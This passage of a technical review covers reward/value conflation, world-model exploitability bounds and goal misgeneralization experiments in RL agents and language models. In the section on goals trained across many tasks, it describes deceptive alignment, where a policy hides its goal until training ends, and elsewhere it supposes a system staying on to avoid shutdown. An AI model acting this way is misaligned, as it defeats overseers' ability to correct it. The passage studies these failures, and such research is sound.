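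A larger delivery reward, M, makes the problem worse. The value of standing at the door rises with M, so a given β adds more to the door's proxy reward. As ε approaches 0, the β needed to trap the robot approaches 1/M.

### How preference learning produces the mixture

Designers sometimes reward progress on purpose, because frequent rewards speed up learning. Marklund and colleagues focus on reward models, which can learn the same flaw from human choices without anyone intending it.

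In the common method of Christiano and colleagues (2017), people compare pairs of short recordings, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The method assumes that a person prefers recording h to recording h′ with probability

σ(total reward in h − total reward in h′),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. But people also care about where a recording leaves off. Someone who watches the robot arrive at a door may prefer that recording because a delivery is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues model such a person by adding the value of the last state to the rewards that came before it.

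Suppose each comparison shows two single steps from the same state, one ending in state a and the other in state b. The reward for the shared starting state cancels out, so the person prefers the first step with probability σ(V\*(a) − V\*(b)). The reward model predicts this probability as σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)), and with unlimited data the best fit makes the two differences equal. If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states, r̂ and V\* can differ only by a constant, so the reward model has learned the value function up to that constant. This result is Theorem 2, and it corresponds to β = 1.

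In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 0.01, counting the depot as 0, the learned reward is about 18.6 at the door and 19.8 for a handover. The intended cycle scores about 0.38 per step under this reward, and standing at the door scores 18.6. Theorem 3 states that any policy that maximises the learned reward truly earns −1 whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²),

which is about 1.01 here. Since deliveries are worth making only if M exceeds 1, the failure covers nearly every case in which the robot has a reason to leave the depot.

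Theorems 2 and 3 assume that evaluators know the true value of each state and compare single steps. The rewards within a recording count for more when the recording is longer. Marklund and colleagues hold that the reward model would then learn some mixture of reward and value, and that severe misalignment would still follow. They do not derive how β depends on recording length, so it is unclear how serious the effect is for the recordings that evaluators actually watch.

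It also matters how people judge actions when they choose between them. If they judged each action by its advantage, meaning how much worse it is than the best available action, standing at the door would score about −1.19 and handing over the parcel would score 0, so the robot would hand it over. Knox and colleagues (2024) note that using an exact advantage function as the reward preserves the optimal policies, but they found that agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated that function.

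### Where the trap can occur

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to this error when it has both high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often and high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose true reward is well below average. Both kinds of state are common in long tasks, where success is rare and the steps towards it are easy to repeat.

However, their proof covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their best empirical illustration is a video from Ibarz and colleagues (2018) of an agent trained on a learned reward for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To finish the level, the agent had to cross a ladder and fetch a key, but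 it stayed at the top of the ladder. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and finishing the level would have ended the game. This fits the theory well, although one video cannot rule out other explanations.

Their other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn to treat a minute of resisting a compulsion, an early step in treatment, as rewarding. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist could collect more reward by prompting short abstentions forever than by curing the patient. Similarly, if the designer wants a system to shut down, a reward for steps towards shutdown could give the system a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

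In the delivery example, giving the +1 only once per parcel would remove the reason to stand at the door. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-intentioned provider would likewise repair the therapist once the behaviour came to light, but they think the repaired system might find another intermediate step to repeat. Their argument is therefore strongest for tasks with many intermediate steps that nobody has listed in advance.

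Standing at the door helps bring about a delivery, so it is not a spurious feature, but the arithmetic does not depend on why the proxy rewards a state. Suppose a reward model gave 0.2 for every step in which a lamp was lit, and the robot had to stay by the lamp's control panel in the depot to keep it on. If deliveries were as rare as in the example, an undiscounted planner would stay by the panel, because 0.2 per step exceeds the average of about 0.19 from delivering.

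A flawed proxy can also do harm without any planning horizon. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which an optimiser divides limited resources among several goods but its proxy counts only some of them. In one example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Starting from x = y = 3, maximising the proxy drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25, so true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Starting from x = y = 2, where true utility is 4, the same endpoint is a slight improvement. The damage depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected good can fall. In the three-state example, the total loss has no such limit, because the robot can go on losing 1 per step for as long as it runs.

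### Goals that training rewards across many tasks

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) make a broader and less formal argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They consider a future system trained to predict data and then fine-tuned with human feedback on many computer-based tasks. All else equal, they expect its policy to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward.

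Training on more varied tasks should break many accidental correlations, such as the one in CoinRun, but correlations that hold in most tasks may survive. Ngo and colleagues give the example of acquiring resources. Money or computing power helps with many real-world tasks, so training could reinforce resource acquisition often enough for the system to pursue it as a goal. They list this under spurious correlations, but resources usually help cause success. Pursuing resources as a goal is closer to the mistake in the keys-and-chests environment, and to treating a means as an end, except that here the reward function can be correct and the policy wrong.

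The argument assumes a good deal about how such a policy works:

- The policy plans towards goals. It represents outcomes and the actions that lead to them, and it consistently chooses actions that it predicts will bring about the outcomes it favours. Ngo and colleagues call the extent to which existing policies do this an important open question.
- Its goals are broad enough to carry over to new situations and longer time frames. As indirect support, they cite InstructGPT, a language model that learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French.
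- Training ends before deployment, so it no longer corrects the policy. They make this assumption for simplicity.

Even granting all this, consistent correlation with reward is not enough to select the wrong goal. If the reward is correct, "do the task, and acquire resources when they help" correlates with reward at least as well as "acquire resources". Training would also penalise collecting unneeded resources if doing so lowered reward on some tasks. For the argument to hold, something else must therefore favour the cruder goal, such as a bias towards simplicity. Ngo and colleagues appeal to such a bias to explain why goals might be broad, and they allow that a policy could learn several goals at once, including the intended one. Their conclusion is plausible but is not a prediction about any particular system.

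The argument is stronger about what happens once a planner has the wrong goal. If a planner's reward model is systematically biased, a better world model can make the planner more competent at pursuing that goal, although it would normally make the planner more reliable.

A long horizon could also keep training from correcting the goal. Consider a policy that wants something other than what its trainers want and can tell when it is in training. Suppose that acting on its own goal is worth 1 per step, that it is corrected immediately if it does so during training, and that 100 steps of training remain. Acting now is worth 1. Behaving as the trainers wish until training ends and then acting on the goal is worth γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ), which is about 0.0003 for γ = 0.9 and about 37 for γ = 0.99. The policy with γ = 0.9 therefore reveals its goal and is corrected, while the policy with γ = 0.99 waits.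 Ngo and colleagues call the second behavior deceptive alignment. It requires knowledge of the training process that the delivery robot and the agents in small grids do not have.

### When a world model reverses the ranking of plans

A planner with a correct reward function can make similar mistakes if its world model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by comparing how two transition models rank policies. Let T be the real environment's transition model, T′ the planner's world model, and J_T(π) the value of policy π under T. The pair is exploitable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ with

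J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In the lamp example, the confused world model ranks pressing the switch above checking the address, although checking is truly better, so the pair is exploitable. A model that overestimated every policy's value by the same amount would be inaccurate but not exploitable, because the definition depends only on how the policies are ranked.

This is Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable reward functions, with transition models in place of rewards. They proved that hackability is almost unavoidable when every randomised policy is allowed. The theorem also holds for any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning roughly that it includes some policy along with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. For finite sets of policies, however, they stated that every reward function has some unhackable proxy that ranks the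 policies differently from the original without rating them all equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their statement. If each policy is represented as a point recording how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, the points must not all lie on a single line.

The proof for rewards does not carry over to world models, because a policy's value is linear in the reward function but depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way. The paper therefore looks at small changes to a policy. If a small change increases value under one model and decreases it under the other, the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. To avoid such pairs, the same small changes must increase value under both models at every policy, and the paper proves that the two models must then rank all policies identically.

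So on any policy set with an open subset, a world model is exploitable unless it preserves the entire ranking of policies or all policies are equally good under one of the two models. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this. Restricting it to a finite set sometimes does, but the paper gives a counterexample showing that the general guarantee for rewards does not extend to world models.

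Exploitability is less serious than it sounds, because a model counts as exploitable if it reverses the ranking of a single pair of policies, even if their values differ by only a millionth. For a planner, the size of a reversal matters more than whether one exists.

### The safe horizon

The same paper therefore introduces a tolerance, ε, unrelated to the transition probability in the three-state example. Two models are ε-exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π′ by more than ε under one model, and π′ is better than π by more than ε under the other. The paper then derives how far ahead an agent can look before ε-exploitability becomes possible.

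Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. For each state and action, compare the probabilities that the two models assign to each next state, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. The model error δ is the largest result over all states and actions, so δ = 0.01 means that the world model misplaces at most one percentage point of probability in any prediction. The safe horizon is

H(ε, δ) = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

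If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. For a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 32.2 |

Making the model 100 times more accurate, from an error of 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only from 11 steps to 101. These figures overstate the safe horizon for a task whose only reward is a single 1 for success. Returns in such a task lie between 0 and 1, so no reversal could exceed a tolerance of 1, and a designer would need a much smaller tolerance.

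The proof rests on a bound for how much the two models can disagree about any one policy. Writing h for the effective horizon, this is

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

If the ranking of two policies reverses, with a gap of more than ε in each direction, the disagreements about the two policies add up to more than 2ε. Each disagreement is at most B, so B must be greater than ε. The safe horizon is the h at which B equals ε.

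A two-state environment shows that the bound cannot be improved. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives nothing and has no exit. One action is safe and the other leads to the dead end with probability δ, but the world model swaps them. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11 steps, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the confused planner, which picks the risky one, loses 1. At a horizon of 101 steps, the values are 101 and 50.5. The horizon is about 9 times as long and the loss is about 50 times as large, because an agent that enters the dead end at any step loses all its later rewards.

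When the model error is small enough, B is roughly δh², whereas an error in the reward function changes value by at most an amount proportional to h. Part of B's growth with h comes from measuring the loss in absolute terms. If a designer accepts a loss of up to a tenth of the highest possible return, the bound allows a horizon of about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001, so the safe horizon grows almost in proportion to 1/δ. The 1,100-step figure is more appropriate than 101 steps only if larger losses are acceptable when the possible return is higher.

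H is also a worst-case guarantee, so a plan that exceeds it may still succeed. The paper compares the bound with the actual reversals for pairs of models in a small three-state environment at γ = 0.9, where no policy can be worth more than 10. One pair had δ = 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. Another had a smaller error, δ = 0.64, but a larger reversal of 4.35. A third pair, with δ = 0.14, ranked all the tested policies identically. The size of the model error was a poor predictor of the reversal, which depended on whether the errors favoured the wrong policies.

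Typical cases offer only limited reassurance, because a planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted return. This search favours plans whose returns the model overestimates. The bound does not show how much this matters in practice, but experiments on planners can measure it.

The largest error, δ, is difficult to measure. Tests of a world model usually report its average accuracy on recorded data, while δ is the error for the worst combination of state and action, including combinations the agent has never tried. Causal confusion tends to produce a low average error and a large δ. A model trained on delivery records could predict ordinary deliveries almost perfectly and still be wrong by 0.45 about the switch. By the formula, its safe horizon at a tolerance of 0.1 would be only 1.2 steps.

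### What success at long tasks implies

The same mathematics gives some grounds for optimism. If a wrong world model ruins long plans, an agent that succeeds at long tasks probably does not have a very wrong one. *General agents contain world models* formalizes this argument for agents that receive a goal as input.

In this setting, a goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate f up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, it succeeds with at least 1 − f times the best achievable probability. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes it fully, and every state is reachable from every other.

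Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − f))).

Suppose the delivery robot will press the switch 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, seeing at most 70 deliveries or seeing more than 70. A robot that treats each press as having a 50% chance of leading to a delivery will choose the first. One that has confused the lamp with its cause, and so expects a delivery after 95% of presses, will choose the second and almost always fail. An observer can estimate the probability implicit in the robot's behaviour by varying the threshold and noting where its choice changes.

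For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error can be at most 0.37 with goals of depth 5 and 0.07 with goals of depth 101. The confused robot is off by 0.45, so it cannot be this competent at all goals of depth 5. The paper also reports that its procedures recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* relaxes this assumption further, requiring competence only at goals that offer two alternatives.

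The result depends on long goals. A second theorem concerns myopic agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve immediately after their first action. Even an optimal myopic agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best for each goal. Competence at short tasks is therefore weak evidence about the world model an agent would use for longer ones.

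Relative to the true probability, the guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of depth 101 could be off by up to 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. It might treat a rare accident as impossible or as several times more likely than it is. Even at depth 10,001, the error for P = 0.5 can be about 0.0075. If every prediction were off by that much, a planner that used the extracted model for a different reward would have a safe horizon of only about 12.6 steps at a tolerance of 1. The agent itself may do much better on the goals in the theorem, because the theorem assumes it is competent at them.

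As with the theorems about robust agents, this competence does not ensure that the agent has the right goal, because it pursues whatever goal someone gives it. In the three-state example, the robot at the door could know every transition probability exactly and carry out any sequence of subgoals on request, but it would still earn −1 per step if its designers had it maximise the flawed proxy.

An accurate world model can still help an observer identify an agent's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer the goal from the agent's behaviour and a model of its environment. For example, a robot that stands at a door for thousands of steps, when it could hand over the parcel in one, is clearly not maximising deliveries. But the inference needs situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, and the original CoinRun levels contain none.

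## Experiments on agents trained with a correct reward

In these experiments, researchers train an agent while some feature is correlated with reward, then break the correlation and see whether the agent follows the feature or the reward. They usually introduce the correlation themselves, for example by always putting the goal in the same place, but sometimes they use one that already exists in the environment. The reward function is correct throughout, so it cannot explain why an agent follows the feature instead.

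A low score after the change could also come from a capability failure, so researchers have to check that the agent still moves and avoids obstacles as well as before. An agent can collect some reward by accident, so they also need to know how much it would collect if it ignored the intended goal.

### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorising a few of them. The agents saw only pixels. Each agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with a discount factor of 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of 1,000 steps.

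In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end. In goal misgeneralization, it reaches the end but misses the coin. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

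Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. Two percent is about 2,000 levels if the training set was the usual 100,000. An agent that runs to the right and ignores the coin often gets no reward in those levels.

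Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, 10 random seeds and a network with memory. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they collected visible coins mostly by accident. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level. So in CoinRun, moving a few coins a long way or all the coins a short way was enough for agents to learn to collect coins throughout the level.

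Deciding whether an agent in a video game is still competent takes some judgement. Langosco and colleagues tested their formal diagnosis, which compares "agent" and "device" explanations of behaviour, on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The diagnosis gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position came from an agent pursuing a goal. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The formula can therefore separate clear cases, but the test did not involve a trained network.

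### Position, colour and shape in mazes

The researchers set up a similar correlation in a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the trained agent kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

Varying the goal's location helped less here than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and trained different agents with regions of different sizes. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. One possible explanation is that a mouse heading for the corner ends up close to the cheese, so it loses little reward. However,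 the same should apply to coins in the last 20% of a CoinRun level, and agents trained on those levels did learn to go for the coin. It is therefore hard to predict how much variation a new task would need.

In a second version of the maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so position could not serve as a proxy. The test levels contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. This counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

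In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to examine whether such agents favour colour over shape. They first noticed a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about 50% of the time but gems only about 20%. Some of the 89% could therefore reflect which object the agent could see.

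The researchers built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 cells, in which both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial network weights and the training levels. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 when moving randomly. Most of the agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, but others still chose the gem.

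The behaviour seems to result from how the network receives colours. It receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either grid. An agent that uses the green grid can still detect a yellow gem but has difficulty detecting a red line. On a plain black background, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green line. This preference accounted for 56% of the variance in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the choice of grid explains much but not all of the behaviour.

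That choice did not affect reward in training, and it could change with the seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Test results from one trained agent may therefore be weak evidence about another agent from the same training procedure. The researchers caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn any general idea of shape, so more complex agents could behave differently.

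### Keys and chests

In the keys-and-chests game, also set in a maze, the proxy (collecting keys) does help produce reward. The agent gets a reward for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. At least half of the keys were useless, and collecting them delayed the final reward, which lowers a discounted return. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests.

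Here the agent treated a means as an end even though its reward was correct. It also made an error that fits the definition of causal confusion more closely. The top right corner of the screen displays the keys the agent is carrying. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures, which could not open anything, while chests remained closed.

### Different proxies in the policy and the value estimate

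PPO trains a policy (the actor) and a critic that estimates the value of each state. Langosco and colleagues examined the two separately in CoinRun.

The researchers tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When the researchers measured which pixels affected the estimate most, the wall at the end mattered at least as much as the coin.

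Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, so an actor that pursued what the critic rated highly would have stopped there or returned. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, although the designers wanted the agent to get the coin.

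The evidence about the critic is less certain than the evidence about the actor. No training level had any space beyond the wall, so a low estimate there might only reflect that the critic was never trained on such images. The mismatch would still matter if someone reused the critic in a planner to score future positions. The planner would probably stop at the wall, whereas the original policy would run through it, so watching the policy would not show what the planner would do.

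### Following a partner that is wrong

Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that a different team had built to learn from demonstrations. In a simulated 3D world with obstacles, the agent had to visit five coloured spheres in the right order, which changed with each episode. It got a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative one for visiting any other. During training, a partner bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order and then disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

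The partner's path was only evidence of the correct order of the spheres. To break the link, Shah and colleagues introduced an "anti-expert", a bot that always went to an incorrect sphere. The agent followed it around the obstacles and received repeated penalties. It did far worse than it would have by acting randomly or doing nothing, either of which would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

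The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. In training, however, it had never met a partner whose order led to penalties. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits. A separate training signal taught the agent to predict its partner's location, which may have made following easier to learn, but this signal did not reward following.

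A second test shows why the agent's competence made the result worse. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was also a failure to generalise, but a stuck agent visits few wrong spheres. The agent that followed the anti-expert could still navigate well, so it visited more of them.

### Correlations that fail later in an episode

In the tests so far, the researchers changed something about the environment. An agent that runs for longer than it did in training can reach new situations without any such change, which is more directly relevant to long horizons. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid with apples, monsters and shields. An apple gives a reward of 1, and colliding with a monster gives a reward of −1 unless the agent has a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield disappear. Shields themselves give no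 reward. The best policy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, and then collect apples.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" lead to nearly the same behaviour. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, and they collected fewer apples than those trained on 200 steps. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200.

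A 25-step test would not have revealed the problem. The agents' behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present, so they did not entirely ignore the change. The result also suggests that training can be shorter than the final task, as long as the agent experiences situations in which the correlation breaks.

An agent can also break a correlation by becoming more skilled. In another of their grids, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. There is room for ten trees, and new ones appear more often when more are standing. When n trees are left, the chance of a new one is

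0.3 × log(1 + n)/log(11),

with a minimum of one in a million. With one tree left the chance is about 0.09, and with none left it is one in a million. The agent acts and learns continuously, with no separate test and no resets.

At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always meant more reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It eventually learned to leave enough trees standing for new ones to appear. When the researchers lowered the minimum chance of a new tree appearing to zero, the agent still cut down all the trees, but the forest could never recover, so further training could not correct the mistake.

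### Correlates that nobody planted

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so these examples are weak evidence of how often it happens. Pong provides some evidence that goal misgeneralization can go unnoticed in ordinary training. In Pong, an early video game, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the agent's reward depends on the points scored.

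In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions people can read. The agents extract objects from the screen, calculate relations between them, such as distance, and choose an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree mostly used the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

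The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so its position closely matches the ball's height, with a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play. Because this correlation appears under a random policy, it is part of the game, unlike the one in the Frozen T-Maze, which depends on the agent's habits. The ball also flickers, and Delfosse and colleagues think this may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable feature than the ball.

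They then hid the opponent, which kept playing. The scores of their readable agents and of conventional deep networks both fell to the level of a random policy. Before this test, the researchers had mapped which parts of the image affected the deep networks' decisions. These importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play. The maps showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not what the network used it for.

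In a second test, the opponent remains visible but stands still after it returns the ball, so its position no longer follows the ball as the ball approaches the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance also drops when the opponent's behaviour changes. This is some evidence that the deep networks did not fail only because they had never seen a screen with one paddle. Delfosse and colleagues found that readable agents trained without any information about the opponent could play the game with the opponent visible or hidden. The ball therefore gives an agent enough information to play well, but the other agents had no need to use it.

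Blüml and colleagues extended the approach to about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, most of them intended to be easier than the originals. In one, the agent has to cross a road where the cars stand still. In another, the shields in *Space Invaders* move sideways by one or three pixels. Every type of agent scored lower overall on the variations. The readable agents had the smallest drop, at 20%. Agents that used the IMPALA algorithm and a more complex network still scored above expert human level on average. Blüml and colleagues also tested 128 people on 15 of the games and report that the people adapted far better than the agents.

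They conclude that reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The drops in score show that agents depend on details that should not matter, but they do not identify which detail or show that the agent used it as a substitute for the goal. In Pong, the decision tree and the measured correlation point to a particular spurious feature. In the game with stationary cars, the agent might be unable to cope with an unfamiliar scene, which Langosco and colleagues would count as a capability failure.

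### Language models and unneeded tools

A language model can pick up an accidental pattern even without reward training. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with exactly two unknown variables. In every example, the computer asked the user for each value before giving the answer. When the researchers then asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

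In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can produce a similar mistake in a model that chooses between tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a publicly available language model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths questions from the DeepMath collection, for which Python is useful. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

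Training used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question (eight here) and makes the model more likely to produce those whose reward is above the group's average. Training lasted 30 steps with 64 questions in each, so each question came up about twice.

In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one kind. Three cues had some association with search: a label that looked like an entry in a web index, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. Three others, such as the header of a programming notebook, were associated with code. None of the cues indicated whether a question needed a tool.

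The counterfactual evaluation compared how often the trained model used the unneeded tool on the same questions with and without the cue. After training with the web-index label on factual questions, the model searched on 40.1% of simple maths problems from GSM8K when they carried the label and on 0.9% when they did not, an increase of 39.2 percentage points and the largest in the study. On DeepMath, the same label raised the search rate by 19.9 points. The "reference" tag raised it by 20.1 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on DeepMath, and the instruction about answer tags raised it by 9.5 points on GSM8K and 21.7 on DeepMath. When the model had trained without any of these cues, adding them at test time changed the search rate by less than 2 points.

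A test of final answers alone could easily have missed this. The model searched far more often with the web-index label, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. The instruction about answer tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. This 11.8-point drop is larger than the 9.5-point rise in searches, so the instruction probably affected more than the choice of tool.

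Whether the reward was correct depends on what the designer wanted. It correctly identified right answers but didn't penalise unneeded searches, so a designer who also cared about the resources that searches use would call it incomplete. Yang and colleagues could remove the effect by penalising unneeded tool calls.

### Does competence make shortcuts more likely?

The cues for code had little effect. After the researchers added them to maths questions in training, the cues raised unneeded use of Python on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, and the cue with the largest effect also raised it by 4.1 points in a model trained without cues. Yang and colleagues noticed that the model had become much better at factual questions but not at maths. They propose that a model forms a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use reliably.

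The cues themselves might also have caused the difference, so as a control the researchers swapped them, putting the code cues on factual questions and the search cues on maths questions. The table gives the change in unneeded tool use across the three cues and two test sets in each group.

| | Cue on factual questions in training | Cue on maths questions in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cue associated with search | +7.7 to +39.2 points (searches) | −1.2 to +2.2 points (Python) |
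| Cue associated with code | 0.0 to +3.5 points (searches) | −0.3 to +5.2 points (Python) |

A clear shortcut appeared only when the model was learning to use search and the cue was already related to search. Code cues on factual questions had little effect even though the model learned that task well, so progress on the task was not enough to produce a clear shortcut. The associations the model had before this training probably mattered a great deal.

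The evidence that competence enables shortcuts is weak. The model learned only one of the two tasks, so the comparison rests on one success and one failure. The tasks also differ in subject, tool and test questions, and any of these could contribute to the result. Each condition was trained only once, with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw preferences change between agents that differed only in their seeds, so one run per condition cannot show how much of a difference is due to chance. The large effects with all three search cues make it unlikely that the shortcut was an accident, but they do not explain why no shortcut appeared in the maths runs.

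A simpler explanation is that a shortcut forms when using a tool raises reward during training. GRPO has nothing to reinforce when all eight answers to a question earn the same reward. On factual questions, accuracy rose from about 25% to 55% in a run without cues, so answers that used search probably often earned more reward than those that did not. Training could then reinforce searching together with whatever else was in the question. On DeepMath, accuracy went from about 58% to 56%, so there may have been little reason to reinforce the use of Python.

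The two explanations make different predictions for a model that is already skilled with a tool before training. If competence creates the vulnerability, the model should pick up the shortcut easily. If reinforcement during training creates it, the model should pick up less of the shortcut, because most of its answers already succeed. Yang and colleagues' experiment does not distinguish between the explanations, because the model's skill with search and the reward it gained from searching increased together. One could separate them by starting from models with different levels of skill, training each with several seeds, and measuring the effect of the cue at regular intervals.

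### How strong the correlation has to be

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably one cue, the instruction about answer tags, indicated a factual question. They changed the share of questions with this cue that were factual, and the rest were maths questions.

| Share of cued questions that were factual | Rise in searches on DeepMath (points) | Rise in searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
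| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The researchers suggest a threshold, which would lie between 70% and 80% here. But they tested only one cue, with one run at each level, so the relationship could well be more gradual, and other cues could have different thresholds.

In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels made a large difference, but here the shortcut survived even when 20% of the cued questions were exceptions. The difference may be due to how much reward is lost by following the spurious feature. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, so each exception trains it strongly against the shortcut. A model that searches unnecessarily can ignore the results and still get full reward for the right answer. If this is correct, adding exceptions to the training data will help much less when the mistake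 loses little reward during training, even if the same mistake would do serious harm later.

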